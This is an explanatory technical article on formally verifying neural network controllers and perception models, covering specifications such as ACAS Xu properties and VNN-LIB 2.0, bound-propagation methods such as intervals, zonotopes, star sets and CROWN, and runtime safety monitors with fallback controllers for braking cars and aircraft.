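# Formal verification of neural network controllers and perception models, and its use in safety monitors

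## What is verified, and what does a safety monitor do?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precise requirement, usually with a computer program searching for the proof. Chip designers use it routinely, and programmers use it to find bugs and security holes (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces the subject back to a 1949 paper in which Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer.

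Neural networks now process camera images in cars, aircraft and robots, and in some designs they also control steering and braking. Training sets a network's parameters from data, so an engineer can learn little from the code about how the network will behave in an unfamiliar situation. Some researchers try to prove properties of the network, or of the whole machine it controls. Others leave the network unverified and instead prove properties of a safety monitor, a small program that watches the running system and hands control to a simpler controller before an accident becomes unavoidable.

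Either way, the verifier (the program that looks for the proof) needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. According to Seshia and colleagues, it outputs yes or no, and a no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a concrete run in which the property fails.

### A car that has to stop

A car is driving towards a stationary obstacle. A perception network estimates the distance to the obstacle from a picture taken by the car's front camera. A second network, the controller, takes that estimate and the car's speed and outputs a braking command $u$ between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). Control engineers call the physical system that responds to the command the plant, and they describe it by equations of motion. In this example, the plant is the car on its road. Braking changes the car's speed, which changes its distance from the obstacle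 and therefore the next picture. The controller and plant running together in this way form a closed loop.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, used a braking system of this kind to try out their verifier, and Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, work with a version whose numbers are convenient to keep in mind. The state of the plant is just the distance $d$ in metres and the speed $v$ in metres per second. The controller acts 20 times a second, and in each step of 0.05 seconds

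$$d \to d - 0.05\,v, \qquad v \to v - 0.05\,(2.53 + 5.40\,u).$$

At 20 m/s, the car travels one metre between consecutive pictures, and full braking slows it by about 0.4 m/s in that time. Each picture is only 32 by 32 pixels.

### What the network computes

A trained network is usually a fixed function, so the same picture always gives the same estimate. Most verification methods assume a ReLU network. The simplest sort is feedforward, where numbers pass from one layer to the next and never loop back. Each layer first applies an affine map, $z = Wx + b$, which multiplies the incoming numbers by fixed weights and adds fixed constants. It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\max(0, z)$, which replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer often leaves out the ReLU. Albarghouthi gives a very small example, $\max(0, 2x + 1)$. An input of 1 gives 3, and an input of −3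 gives −5 after the affine map and 0 after the ReLU.

Each step of the network's computation is simple, but the kink at zero makes the whole network hard to analyse. Each unit is either on, passing its number along, or off. If we fix which units are on, the entire network becomes one affine map, which is easy to analyse. But the braking controller in the example has two layers of 400 and 300 units, which gives $2^{700}$ combinations of on and off. Far fewer can occur when the inputs are only a distance and a speed, but a camera image has many more inputs. Exact analysis takes so much computation because of the number of cases.

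### Why a test is not a proof

A test runs the network on one input and checks the output. If each pixel of a 32-by-32 greyscale picture can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 2,400 digits. Most are noise that no camera would produce, but there are still far too many plausible ones to test, and inputs such as distance or speed can vary continuously. Passing every test may therefore support a statistical claim about similar inputs, but it cannot rule out a failure on an input that wasn't tested.

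Testing is still good at finding faults. Falsification is a directed form of testing that searches for an input that breaks the requirement. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, describe it as effective for finding bugs but a weaker guarantee than verification. The search may fail because no fault exists, or because it did not try the inputs that cause one.

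A proof works on the whole set of inputs at once. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, put the standard problem in one line. Given a set $C$ of inputs and a network $f$, prove or disprove that

$$f(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } x \in C.$$

Finding the exact minimum of $f$ over $C$ is generally very hard, but any non-negative number that is certain to lie below the minimum is enough for the proof.

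The toy network $g(x) = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$, with inputs between −1 and 1, shows what verification involves. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This proves a bound for infinitely many inputs without any test runs. The bound is looser than it could be, because when one term is positive the other is zero, so the true outputs only run from 0 to 1. The interval from 0 to 2 is an over-approximation, which is a set that contains every possible output and may contain other values too.

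Now put three requirements to it.

- "The output never exceeds 2.5." The bound of 2 settles this. The property is verified.
- "The output never exceeds 0.5." The input 1 gives the output 1, which is a counterexample. The property is falsified.
- "The output never exceeds 1.5." This is true, but the bound of 2 is too loose to show it, and no counterexample exists to be found. The property stays unresolved.

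A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The crude bound above is sound but incomplete. Treating positive and negative inputs separately would finish the proof, because one term is zero in each half and the bound drops to 1. This takes negligible computation with two units, but in the exact method that *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) builds on, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Over-approximation is faster but gives up completeness.

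Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, because an unsound verifier can certify an unsafe system, while an incomplete one wastes effort and sometimes leaves a good system without a certificate. The scoring at the annual competition for network verifiers reflects this. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, a correct answer earns 10 points, a timeout or an "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150.

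An unresolved verdict is not evidence that the system is unsafe, and a thousand simulated runs without a crash do not prove that it is safe. Simulations "are not sound", according to one tool's description in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* by Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), which covers a sister competition for networks in control loops.

### The network, the loop and the monitor

People say that a neural controller "has been verified" and can mean quite different things by it.

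Verification may cover the network alone. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call this open-loop verification in *Closing the Loop*. For the braking controller, the property could be that the command is at least 0.9 whenever the estimated distance is between 25 and 30 metres and the speed is between 18 and 20 m/s. A proof would guarantee that command, but not that the car stops before the obstacle. Under the equations above, a car that starts 25 metres away at 20 m/s and brakes at 0.9 throughout needs about 27 metres to stop. If the perception network reports 50 metres when the obstacle is 25 metres away, the property does not apply.

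For the perception network, a typical property is that small changes to the pixels of a given picture move the estimate by no more than, say, a metre. Proving this shows that the estimate is stable near that picture, but not that it is correct. Albarghouthi considers a proof of full correctness unrealistic for tasks like image recognition, because nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. Proofs about the network alone make the fewest assumptions, since they need no equations for the car or the road. They do assume that the running program computes the function the verifier analysed, and Ladner and colleagues point out that many verifiers use exact arithmetic while real programs round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines deployed networks for reasons like this.

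In a closed-loop proof, the verifier starts from a set of possible states of the car, computes every state the car could be in at each later moment (the reachable set), and shows that none of them is a collision. A verifier can also try to prove that the car reaches a goal, such as coming to rest. In one test problem that Sasaki and colleagues describe, a car starts roughly 80 to 100 metres behind another, with both travelling at about 30 m/s. The front car suddenly slows. The verifier must show that the gap stays above a safe distance, which depends on the rear car's speed, for the next 5 seconds, and the proof does not cover what happens after that.

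That controller receives the true gap as a number. If the system uses a camera, the proof also needs a description of every picture the camera could take at a given distance and speed, which standard physics doesn't provide. Researchers therefore use a perception surrogate, a model that generates such pictures and stands in for the camera. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee carries over to the real system only to the extent that the surrogate is faithful. A closed-loop proof establishes what we want to know about the car, but it assumes the stated starting region, the equations of the plant and, where there is a camera, the surrogate.

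The third thing to verify is the monitor together with its fallback controller. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) defines a runtime monitor as a lightweight software module that runs alongside the controlled system and warns when a stated property fails. A warning alone does not stop a car, so in the Simplex architecture the monitor can also switch to a simple controller that has been proven safe. In the braking example, that controller would do nothing but brake fully.

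Full braking slows the car by $2.53 + 5.40 = 7.93$ m/s every second, so it needs $v^2/(2 \times 7.93)$ metres to stop, a little over 25 metres from 20 m/s. The spare distance is the distance to the obstacle minus this stopping distance. While the car brakes fully, both distances shrink at the same rate, so the spare distance stays constant. If it is positive when the fallback takes over, the car stops before reaching the obstacle. The monitor therefore only has to switch to the fallback while the spare distance is positive, with a margin for the metre or so that the car travels between checks.

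That argument doesn't depend on the neural network, so the car would stop even if the network were broken. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, treat this independence as an essential quality of the approach. In their opening example, the unproved controller is a human pilot rather than a neural network. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16, and an automatic system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

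The monitor must intervene while a collision can still be avoided. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The proof therefore has to identify the states from which the fallback still works, and it depends on an accurate model of the physical system. If a wet road halves the braking force, the car needs 50 metres to stop where the monitor allows for 25, and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also depends on the monitor receiving the correct distance to the wall. If the perception network supplies that distance, a single error can make both the controller and the monitor act wrongly.

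### Two ways to use a proof

To guarantee the car's safety, an engineer can try to verify the neural component before deployment, preferably inside its closed loop, or leave it unverified and verify a monitor that can overrule it.

The main argument for using a monitor is that it is easier to verify than the network. Verifying the monitor gets no harder as the network grows, and Hobbs and colleagues add that it doesn't have to be repeated when the network changes. Verifying a network is an NP-complete problem, so in practice the worst cases become unmanageable as the network's size increases. Sasaki and colleagues report that obstacles remain to applying the methods to the very large networks in many real applications. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of a monitor as separating capability from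 authority, because the learned controller proposes actions but can carry them out only while the monitored conditions hold.

A safety monitor does not make the network drive well. A network that constantly strays towards the limit will constantly trigger the fallback, and a car that keeps braking hard drives badly even if it never hits anything. Hobbs and colleagues therefore warn against using run time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller. A closed-loop proof can cover properties the monitor does not address, such as whether the network completes its task without the fallback.

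Verification and monitoring can also be combined. Seshia and colleagues suggested working out at design time which assumptions about the environment are enough to guarantee safety, and choosing ones the system can check as it runs. The offline proof then shows that the system is safe as long as these assumptions hold, and a monitor checks whether they do.

The choice between verifying the network and verifying a monitor depends on when each is feasible. Verifying the network in its control loop requires a network small enough for the verifier, trustworthy equations for the plant, and some description of what the sensors can output. Verifying a monitor requires a fallback that works from every state in which it might have to take over. A car can brake to a standstill, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight, so its designers need something like a safe circle for it to fly. The monitor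 also needs a reliable measurement of the state that doesn't depend on the network, which a car may not have if its camera is its only view of the road.

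## What has to be specified before anything can be proved?

Before a verifier can prove or disprove a property, people have to specify exactly which inputs or starting states it covers and what must hold for them. The verifier does not check these choices, so any mistake in them carries over into the proof.

### Input and output conditions

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot of memory for certified avionics hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a replacement that needs less than 3 MB. It has 45 neural networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

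Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Its inputs are the distance $\rho$ to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction $\theta$ to it, the intruder's heading $\psi$ relative to one's own, and the two aircraft's speeds, $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

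Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. Property 3 requires that if an intruder is close, straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". In feet, radians and feet per second, that becomes

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\;\; |\theta| \le 0.06,\;\; \psi \ge 3.10,\;\; v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\;\; v_{\text{int}} \ge 960 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; y_{\text{COC}} > \min_i y_i,$$

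where $y_{\text{COC}}$ is the score for "clear of conflict". They proved this for all 42 networks on which they tried it.

The property is weak because any turn satisfies it, even one in the wrong direction. At these speeds the aircraft close at more than 1,900 feet per second, so they are less than a second apart. Katz and colleagues did not show that following the networks' advice avoids collisions, and left that to later work. Their ten properties are still used to test verifiers. Ladner and colleagues had the 2026 competitors check four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems.

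### Local robustness

Often nobody can say in advance which output is right across a whole region. An engineer can still ask that the output stay the same close to an input where the right answer is known. A network is $\delta$-locally robust at an input $x$ if

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \delta \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x) \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

The left side means that no single input number changes by more than $\delta$. Katz and colleagues tested five points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point the largest safe $\delta$ was between 0.025 and 0.05, while at others the property held even at 0.1. They therefore expect that people will have to set the acceptable threshold separately for each point.

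A robustness violation isn't always a fault. Any network that chooses between advisories has to switch from one to another somewhere, and close to that boundary a small change in the input should change the output. *DeepSafe* (2017) reports violations in an ACAS Xu network that experts on the system considered borderline and unimportant. The word "robustness" can also mislead. Cofer (2023), in slides about work by the aerospace company Collins with the European aviation regulator EASA, calls this kind of property "stability" and uses "robustness" for behaviour near the edge of the intended operating conditions.

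Local robustness covers only inputs near the chosen points. Global robustness requires that any two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ within $\delta$ of each other produce similar outputs. Checking it takes two copies of the network, one for each input, which doubles the number of ReLU units, and the inputs are no longer restricted to a small region. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could check this property only for small networks.

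### Monotonicity

Aircraft makers want an onboard computer to estimate how much runway the aircraft needs to stop. The physics models that the authorities have approved take too much memory and computing time, so Airbus has trained small networks to imitate them. Ducoffe (2022) points out in *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation* that too high an estimate is inconvenient, but too low an estimate can put the aircraft off the end of the runway. The natural requirement is therefore that the network's estimate is never lower than the approved model's. This requirement is hard to give to a verifier because the approved model is a large program that engineers can run on any input but cannot write as a short formula.

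Monotonicity is easier to state. If everything else stays the same, a higher speed must never give a shorter distance:

$$v \le v' \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; f(v, w) \le f(v', w) \quad \text{for all } v, v', w,$$

where $w$ stands for the other inputs. For a network with a derivative, this is the same as requiring $\partial f / \partial v \ge 0$ everywhere, which is the form that Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) use in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*. Inputs that can only take separate values have no derivative. Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024), in *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, handle those too, and they compute upper and lower bounds on the share of the input space where monotonicity fails. They expect that future regulations may make such an analysis mandatory.

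Monotonicity also helps with the harder requirement. Suppose the network and the approved model both increase monotonically with speed, and the network's estimate at 65 m/s is at least the approved model's distance at 70 m/s. At any speed in between, the network's estimate is at least its value at 65 m/s, and the approved distance is at most its value at 70 m/s, so one comparison covers the whole interval. However, the guarantee reduces accuracy. In Ducoffe's figures, an ordinary network had a root-mean-square error of 3.3, while a monotonic one trained to guarantee over-estimation in this way had an error of 445.7.

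Neither monotonicity nor local robustness makes an output correct. A network that always estimates a braking distance of zero satisfies both, at every input.

### VNN-LIB, a language for the question

Monotonicity compares two runs of the same network, and VNN-LIB, the standard language for verification problems, had no direct way to express such a comparison until 2026. A user gives the verifier one file containing the network, normally in ONNX format, and a separate VNN-LIB file describing a violation of the property. The verifier proves the property by showing that no input fits that description.

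In version 2.0, the core of a monotonicity query for a braking network with two inputs, speed and weight, could look like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The second declaration makes `g` a copy of `f`. The assertions describe two landings at the same weight, where the second is at least as fast as the first but gets a shorter distance. A full query would also include the ranges of speed and weight.

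Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* why the older version needed replacing. It had no formal grammar, so different verifiers accepted incompatible variants of it. It also allowed only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, people had to merge them into one file, so the verifier checked a combined network that nobody would deploy. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and precisely defines the mathematical problem each file represents. A file can declare several networks and mark two of them as identical or as having the same structure with different weights. Someone who has compressed or retrained a network can use the second option to check whether it still behaves like the original.

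Typing is the other main addition. Each variable now has a declared shape and number type, and a checker rejects files that mix them up. The type also specifies which arithmetic the proof is about, which version 1.0 left open. With `float32`, the proof is about the rounded arithmetic that computers use. With `real`, as in the query above, the user permits exact arithmetic and accepts the risk that the running program behaves differently.

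Ladner and colleagues also list nonlinear operations among the new features, although Roy and colleagues say the arithmetic operators are unchanged. The published grammar lets users multiply variables together but has no sine or cosine, so a competition problem about power grids that needs both builds them into the network. At the 2026 competition, every problem set in the main track was available in the version 2.0 format, and four sets in the second track, including one on the monotonicity of ACAS Xu, were available only in that format.

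### Requirements over time

VNN-LIB has no operators for time, and a requirement on a moving car has to say when it applies. A common form is reach-avoid, in which the system must get to a goal set $G$ within a time $T$ and stay out of an unsafe set $U$ on the way:

$$\text{for every } x(0) \in X_0 \text{ there is a } t \le T \text{ with } x(t) \in G \text{ and } x(s) \notin U \text{ for all } s \le t.$$

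Here $X_0$ is the set of starting states. For the braking car of the previous section, $G$ would be the states with zero speed and $U$ those with no distance left. Many test problems require only reaching $G$ or only avoiding $U$. Sasaki and colleagues describe one in which a cart on a spring must stay inside a box for 20 seconds, and another in which a simple model of a car must reach a small target within 10 seconds.

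The two-car problem from the previous section, a test of cruise control, is worth working through with its numbers. The safe gap is 10 metres plus 1.4 times the rear car's speed. Write $D$ for the gap, $v$ for the rear car's speed, and

$$m(t) = D(t) - 10 - 1.4\,v(t)$$

for the margin, in metres. The front car starts at a position between 90 and 110 and the rear car between 10 and 11, so the gap is between 79 and 100. The rear car's speed is between 30 and 30.2 m/s. In the worst case, the margin at time zero is

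$$79 - (10 + 1.4 \times 30.2) = 26.72.$$

That number describes one instant. Signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements on quantities that change over time, extends it to the full 5 seconds of the problem. The operator $\square_{[0,5]}$ means "at every moment from 0 to 5 seconds", and the requirement becomes

$$\square_{[0,5]}\,\big(m(t) \ge 0\big).$$

The logic also gives each formula a numerical margin. For "at every moment", the margin is the smallest value over the interval, here $\min_{0 \le t \le 5} m(t)$. For "at some moment", written $\lozenge$, it is the largest. The requirement holds if the margin is positive and fails if it is negative. A verifier must show that the margin is not negative for any allowed start, while a falsifier can search for the start that makes it smallest. The operators can be nested, so $\square_{[0,5]}\,(m < 0 \Rightarrow \lozenge_{[0,3]}\, m \ge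 0)$ would allow the gap to become too small as long as the car restores it within 3 seconds.

The 5-second requirement rules out a controller that speeds up hard towards the car in front, but a controller that never brakes could still meet it. The front car starts about 2 m/s faster than the rear car, so at first the margin grows. Then the front car slows, at a rate that settles near 2 m/s². If the rear car held its speed of 30.2 m/s from the worst start, the gap would shrink from 79 to about 67 metres by the end of the 5 seconds, and the margin would still be about 15 metres. If both cars carried on like this, the requirement would fail less than two seconds later. The problem is adequate for comparing verifiers, which is how Sasaki and colleagues use it, but a safety requirement for a real car would need a longer horizon or a front car that brakes harder.

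### Why "detect every pedestrian" resists a formula

All the conditions so far are inequalities between numbers with a known meaning. For a pedestrian detector, the requirement would have to read

$$\text{pedestrian}(I) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \text{detected}(f(I)) \quad \text{for every image } I.$$

The right side is easy to write because it is a condition on the network's output. The left side needs a rule that takes pixel values and decides whether they show a pedestrian. Engineers train a network for this task because nobody can write that rule, and Albarghouthi raised the same difficulty about cats. If a second network served as the rule, a proof would show only that the two networks agree, and both could miss the same person.

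People can label individual images, and local robustness then extends each label to nearly identical images. In the competition's object detection problem, for example, Ladner and colleagues count a property as verified if, under any small change to the pixels of a given picture, the detector still outputs at least one box for the same object with enough confidence. That proof covers a person who was already in a labelled picture, but not someone the camera sees for the first time.

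One reply is to specify a measurable quantity. A network called TaxiNet, which *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) examines, takes a picture from a camera on an aircraft's wing and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. If $p$ is the true offset, the requirement can be

$$|f(I) - p| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every image } I \text{ the camera can take at offset } p.$$

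Other instruments can measure $p$, so nobody has to define what a centreline looks like in pixels. The rest of the system can also use the bound directly. In the braking example, if the distance estimate is never wrong by more than a metre, the monitor subtracts one metre from its spare distance. However, a proof still needs a perception surrogate to supply the images.

Another option is to restrict the operating conditions. The TaxiNet researchers described the situations they searched with six parameters, including the aircraft's starting position and orientation on the runway. Narrower conditions are easier to describe and make a proof more feasible, but the proof covers only those conditions, so a monitor has to check that they hold.

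Both replies suit a runway better than a street. A taxiing aircraft has one offset from the centreline, but a street may contain any number of pedestrians, some half hidden behind parked cars. A bound on the error in a pedestrian's position applies only if the network has detected the pedestrian. For the street, it is probably more promising to specify a requirement on the distance to the nearest object of any kind in the car's path, which a laser scanner can measure during testing.

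### True proofs of the wrong thing

Because a VNN-LIB file describes a violation, a file with contradictory input conditions always yields a proof. For example, ACAS Xu's property 1 concerns an aircraft flying at 1,145 feet per second or more. The networks' speed range ends at 1,200 feet per second, or about 366 metres per second. If an engineer converts the upper limit to metres but forgets the lower one, the file requires a speed that is at least 1,145 and at most 366. No such speed exists, so a sound and complete verifier will correctly report the property as proved, even for a network with random weights. This is called a vacuous proof. An engineer can easily check for one by deleting the condition on the outputs and running the query again. The verifier should then find an input easily, and if it finds none, the input conditions contradict each other.

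No such check exists for a specification that is consistent but wrong. Property 2 for ACAS Xu requires that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. Katz and colleagues found that 35 of the 36 networks they tried violate this reasonable-sounding requirement. They then learned that the violations were acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) still used the property to test repair methods, modifying 34 of the networks until they satisfied it. That is a fair test of a repair method, but it doesn't show that the repaired networks are safer.

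Somebody found the mistake in property 2 by investigating why the networks violated it. If the networks had satisfied it, the verifier would have returned 36 proofs and no counterexamples to examine. A specification that is too weak is therefore harder to catch, and finding the weakness takes someone who knows the aircraft or the car.

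## How is a property of a single network proved?

Once a specification fixes the inputs and the condition on the output, the verifier has to find a bound on the output that holds for every one of those inputs. The available methods trade precision against computing time, and a network with two neurons is enough to compare them. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between −1 and 1, and it computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(z_1) + \text{ReLU}(z_2), \qquad z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_1 - x_2.$$

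The property to prove is $y \le 2.5$. It is true because the largest possible output is 2, which the network reaches whenever $x_1 = 1$. A person can check this by hand, but not for a network with thousands of neurons, so a verifier needs a mechanical procedure.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer from the inputs to the output. For the upper bound of a weighted sum, it uses the upper bound of every input with a positive weight and the lower bound of every input with a negative weight. The ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to both ends of an interval gives the new interval. In the example, $z_1$ and $z_2$ both range from −2 to 2, each ReLU ranges from 0 to 2, and $y$ ranges from 0 to 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the property stays unresolved.

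The interval method takes about as long as running the network twice, once for each end of the intervals (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*). Like the crude bound on the toy network in the first section, it treats the neurons as independent. An output of 4 from that network would need $z_1 = z_2 = 2$, but $z_1$ is 2 only when both inputs are 1, and then $z_2$ is 0. The pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ that can occur fill a diamond with its corners at 2 and −2 on each axis, but the interval method allows every pair in the surrounding square, which has twice the area. In a deep network, the same loss of precision occurs at layer after layer.

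### Straight lines around the kink

To keep track of how neurons' values depend on each other, a verifier has to represent each value as a formula in the network's inputs instead of just a range. Applying an affine map to affine formulas gives another affine formula, but applying a ReLU does not.

Suppose the verifier already has bounds $l \le z \le u$ on a neuron's pre-activation, the value that goes into its ReLU. If $l \ge 0$, the output is simply $z$, and if $u \le 0$, it is 0. Otherwise the neuron is unstable, meaning that it is on for some inputs and may be off for others. The verifier can then enclose the ReLU between two straight lines:

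$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

This is a linear relaxation. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin and may have any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. With $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, the upper line is $(z+2)/2$. Some methods use both the slope-0 and slope-1 lower lines, which form a triangle with the upper line.

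The relaxation is least precise at the kink, $z = 0$, where the true output is 0 and the upper line is at $u|l|/(u+|l|)$. This gap is 1 for both neurons in the example, but only about 0.01 for a neuron whose $z$ ranges from −0.01 to 2, so a neuron that is almost always on adds little error. The error also compounds from layer to layer, because loose bounds $l$ and $u$ make more neurons unstable and widen their gaps, which loosens the bounds on the next layer.

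Smooth activation functions need different bounding lines. In *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) gave rules for tanh, sigmoid and arctan, which curve downwards for positive inputs and upwards for negative ones. If the input interval is entirely positive, a tangent gives the upper bound and the chord between the curve's endpoints gives the lower bound. If it is entirely negative, the roles swap. If it includes zero, both lines are tangents that pass through one endpoint each, and a binary search finds the points of tangency. These functions have no straight sections, so the relaxation is never exact over an interval, however short.

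### Zonotopes and star sets

A zonotope expresses every value in the network through a shared list of noise symbols $\varepsilon_j$, which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1:

$$x_i = c_i + \sum_j g_{ij}\,\varepsilon_j.$$

In the example, $x_1 = \varepsilon_1$ and $x_2 = \varepsilon_2$, so $z_1 = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$ and $z_2 = \varepsilon_1 - \varepsilon_2$. These two formulas describe the diamond exactly. Lemesle and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the expression $x - x$, where $x$ is between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic returns −2 to 2. In a zonotope, both terms contain the same symbol, so they cancel, giving exactly 0.

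A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, so at an unstable ReLU the upper and lower lines must be parallel. In the example, the usual choice is the band between $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1$, with a new noise symbol for the position inside the band:

$$\text{ReLU}(z_1) = \tfrac12 z_1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\varepsilon_3, \qquad \text{ReLU}(z_2) = \tfrac12 z_2 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\varepsilon_4.$$

Adding them gives $y = 1 + \varepsilon_1 + \tfrac12(\varepsilon_3 + \varepsilon_4)$, which lies between −1 and 3. Intervals gave 0 to 4, so the upper bound has improved but the lower bound has worsened. Lemesle and colleagues' verifier, PyRAT, can run several such representations together. Here, combining intervals and zonotopes would give 0 to 3.

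A star set has a centre and weights, like a zonotope, but also allows linear constraints on the symbols, so it doesn't have to be symmetric. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that star sets suit neural networks because an affine map changes only the centre and the weights, and cutting the set along $z = 0$ only adds a constraint. The verifier can therefore treat a ReLU exactly by cutting the set in two and replacing $z$ with 0 in the negative part.

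With two neurons this produces four stars, on which $y$ equals $2x_1$, $x_1 + x_2$, $x_1 - x_2$ and 0. A linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints, finds the largest value on each star. These values are 2, 2, 2 and 0, which proves the property and gives the exact range of $y$. However, the number of stars can double with every unstable neuron.

The approximate version avoids the doubling by keeping a single star. For each unstable ReLU, it adds a variable confined to the triangle, which gives a range of 0 to 3 in the example. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) also describes a relaxed star with an adjustable parameter. Raising the parameter loosens the enclosure, and setting it to zero gives the approximate star.

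*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared these choices on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Property 3 forbids "clear of conflict" when an intruder is close and straight ahead. The zonotope method proved it for 2 networks in 3 seconds, and the approximate star method proved it for 29 in 52 seconds. The exact star method took 1,371 seconds. It proved the property for 42 networks, including 40 that the zonotope method had left undecided, and showed that the other 3 violate it.

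### Working backwards from the output

The method behind several of today's strongest verifiers starts at the output. Zhang and colleagues called it CROWN, and another group published an equivalent analysis under the name DeepPoly. Suppose the verifier has an upper bound on the output in terms of one layer's ReLUs:

$$y \le \sum_j a_j\,\text{ReLU}(z_j) + c.$$

The procedure replaces each ReLU with its upper line where the coefficient $a_j$ is positive and with its lower line where $a_j$ is negative, because multiplying by a negative coefficient turns a lower bound into an upper one. The resulting bound is linear in the pre-activations $z_j$. Substituting $z = Wx + b$ makes it linear in the outputs of the previous layer, and these steps repeat until the bound depends only on the network's inputs.

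In the example, both coefficients are 1, so both ReLUs get the upper line:

$$y \;\le\; \frac{z_1 + 2}{2} + \frac{z_2 + 2}{2} \;=\; \frac{(x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2)}{2} + 2 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The verifier works backwards so that the input $x_2$ cancels. If it had substituted the largest values of $z_1$ and $z_2$ before adding them, the result would have been 4 again.

The relaxation needs the bounds $l$ and $u$ for every neuron, and the verifier gets them by treating each neuron as if it were the output. The program described in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) first runs intervals through the whole network, which finds many neurons that are always on or off. It then runs a backward pass for each layer that still has unstable neurons, and finally one from the output. A faster variant skips the passes for the middle layers, which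 gives looser bounds.

For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, the total work grows as $m^2 n^3$. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues could bound a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Handling tanh or sigmoid instead of ReLU added roughly 20 per cent.

### Choosing the slopes

The lower line's slope $\alpha$ is free, and a poor choice can ruin a bound. Take the lower bound on $y$. Both coefficients are positive, so both ReLUs get the lower line:

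$$y \ge \alpha_1 z_1 + \alpha_2 z_2 = (\alpha_1 + \alpha_2)\,x_1 + (\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,x_2.$$

Zhang and colleagues set the slope to 1 if $u \ge |l|$ and to 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. The area at one neuron is only a rough guide to the effect on the output. In the example, this rule gives $y \ge 2x_1 \ge -2$, although $y$ is never negative. Setting both slopes to 0 gives a lower bound of exactly 0.

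α-CROWN, which *Fast and Complete* introduced for complete verification, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, in much the same way as training adjusts weights. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time without endangering soundness. The upper bound of 3 doesn't improve, because no lower line went into it. In deeper networks an upper bound usually does depend on the slopes, since negative coefficients turn up along the way.

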